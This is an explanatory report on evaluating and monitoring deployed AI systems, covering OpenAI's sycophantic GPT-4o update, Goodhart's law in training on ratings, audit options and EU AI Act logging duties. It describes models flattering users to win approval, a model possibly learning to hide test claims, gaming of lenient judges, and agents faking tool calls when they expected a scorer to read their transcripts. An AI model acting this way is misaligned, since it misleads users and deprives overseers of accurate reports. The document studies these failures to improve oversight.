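No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI now calls wrong.

The A/B test probably deserved the least trust, because training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings, which the test also used, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model with the fault of flattering users will pass such a test because of it.

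The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It cited concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but published no count of people harmed.

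OpenAI knows what it put into the update, which checks it ran and when it withdrew the model, but it is much less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

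OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more confident. It stated as fact that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that this had made the model overly supportive and disingenuous. Neither account reports training the same update without the new thumbs signal and comparing the two models. The incident is good evidence that users in a small trial can approve of a model that its developer soon has to withdraw, but without this comparison it is weaker evidence that training on approval caused the fault.

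After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it hadn't proactively announced this one.

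In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help with users who regret a conversation the next day, but not with those who never find out that ChatGPT misled them.

### How optimization changes what a signal means

A signal can be a good measure until someone starts trying to increase it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a model's average rating is the sum of two parts:

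rating = quality + flattery

Across the versions the company has built so far, quality and flattery, the two parts of the rating, are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The rating's correlation with quality is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which is a very good result for a validation study. If the company picks a version whose rating is two points above average, it can expect 1.6 of those points to come from quality and 0.4 from flattery.

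Selecting among existing versions would still work fairly well here. Training is riskier because it can produce versions unlike any in the validation study. Suppose flattery is easier to learn than quality, and each extra point of flattery lowers quality by 0.4 because a flattering model avoids correcting people. Training that adds five points of flattery then raises the rating by three points but lowers quality by two. The correlation of 0.89 among the old versions doesn't apply to the new one.

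The team's own signal has a similar weakness, because the easiest way to lower B's rate of false test claims may be to stop B from mentioning tests. Developers would then know less about their code.

Schools provide the best-documented case. Shepard cites a large body of research showing that when tests had high stakes, schools moved teaching time to the tested subjects and had pupils practise imitations of the test. Scores rose more than learning did. She therefore wants anyone who claims that a new test improves learning to support the claim with a measure that practice in the test's format can't inflate.

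Sheahan's study of ChatGPT users whose mood worsened did not use sentiment for training. Sheahan says the study used it to find conversations worth a closer look, not as an "optimization target". If a user was upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the only harm was time wasted reading the conversation. If OpenAI had trained on sentiment directly, the model could have learned to cheer people up when it should have told them something unwelcome.

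Even a signal used to search for faults changes as developers act on it. If OpenAI fixes the faults that upset users, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that users don't notice. Worsening sentiment will then be a poorer guide to where the faults are.

Min and colleagues propose a more direct use of logs, in which developers use TraceDance's benchmarks to improve their models. This is reasonable, since developers ought to train against the faults they find. But TraceDance's judges are more lenient than human annotators, so a model trained to satisfy those judges could raise its pass rate while writing more responses that people reject.

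The team can reduce this risk by keeping one measure out of training. For example, it could train B on user ratings and judge the result by comparing reports with tool calls. It should also avoid using that comparison to pick the best of fifty training runs, because doing so is a mild form of optimization. It could then have people label fresh sessions to check whether the comparison still works on the version it chose.

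### What monitoring does to the records

A reporting duty can affect what operators write down. Lin and colleagues note that an evaluation's data depend on which events someone logs, how they define them and how they treat missing information. They argue, but do not measure, that differences in reporting requirements can therefore look like differences in performance. NHTSA's damage threshold reduced what companies had to report, but may not have reduced what they recorded. No study appears to have examined whether reporting duties have changed what AI companies log.

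Rules on reporting and logging could either decrease or increase what a company knows about its incidents. A duty to report every known incident gives the company a reason not to look for incidents, while a duty to keep detailed logs makes it harder to remain unaware of them.

Users who know someone may read their sessions might plausibly leave out confidential work or phrase requests more politely, but there also appears to be no published measurement of this for coding agents. The team could test it by telling all new users about the logging, showing a random half of them a much more prominent notice, and comparing what the two groups ask B to do. If some users responded by switching to another tool, the team would have to measure that outside the session log.

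The best evidence that monitoring can alter records comes from the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents faked tool calls, probably because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts.

### The operator has the data and an interest in the result

The company that runs a system usually has the best information about it. It knows how many sessions took place, which of them involved tests and what the software recorded when something failed. But it also benefits if the failure rate looks low. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, and give Waymo's safety studies as an example. Waymo supplied the mileage these studies needed but also chose the benchmark.

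Lin and colleagues don't think this makes an operator's evaluation invalid. They ask operators to be open about their data, definitions and assumptions, and want independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible. The IIHS study partly does this for Waymo. The sycophancy update has had no such check, since both accounts of its causes come from OpenAI. More generally, Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents among the difficulties common to all kinds of monitoring.

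The table compares three ways of giving outsiders more to go on.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What still depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Definitions, calculations and the choice of comparison | Whether the underlying records are complete and accurate |
| Controlled access, in which investigators read records under agreed conditions | Individual cases, and whether the labels fit them | Which records the investigators see, for how long and for what purpose |
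| External audit against a stated standard | Whether the records and calculations meet the standard | What the software recorded, and often who does the audit and who pays |

Publishing the methods is the cheapest option and the easiest to repeat. Readers could spot a misleading denominator, such as when crashed vehicles are compared with crashes, but they couldn't tell whether a batch of failures was missing.

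Controlled access can uncover missing records, as long as investigators choose what to read. The Hugging Face investigators didn't learn about the faked tool calls until they could look beyond the transcripts OpenAI had selected.

An audit is most useful when the auditor has evidence from outside the company. For example, an auditor of agent B could ask customers for a random 100 sessions from their own records and look for each one in the company's log. If each session independently had a 5% chance of being left out of the log, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing session (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This check covers only customers who keep records and agree to share them.

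The company could combine these arrangements by publishing its counting rule, letting an outside evaluator draw her own sample of sessions, and paying for an occasional audit of whether the log is complete. Customers' privacy limits how much of this can be public, but the evaluator could still publish totals.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require some operators to keep logs. Its main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The rail operator's tool for ranking job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a general coding agent such as B normally wouldn't.

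Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system in use, while providers must collect and analyse data on its performance after it goes on sale. A provider who learns of a serious incident must generally report it within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons.

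The duties on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". These providers must track, document and report serious incidents, but the logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply to the models themselves.

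The Act lets authorities obtain records that an operator might prefer to keep private, but it doesn't require operators to publish how many opportunities a system had to fail. A provider could therefore meet every logging duty and still leave independent researchers unable to calculate a failure rate.
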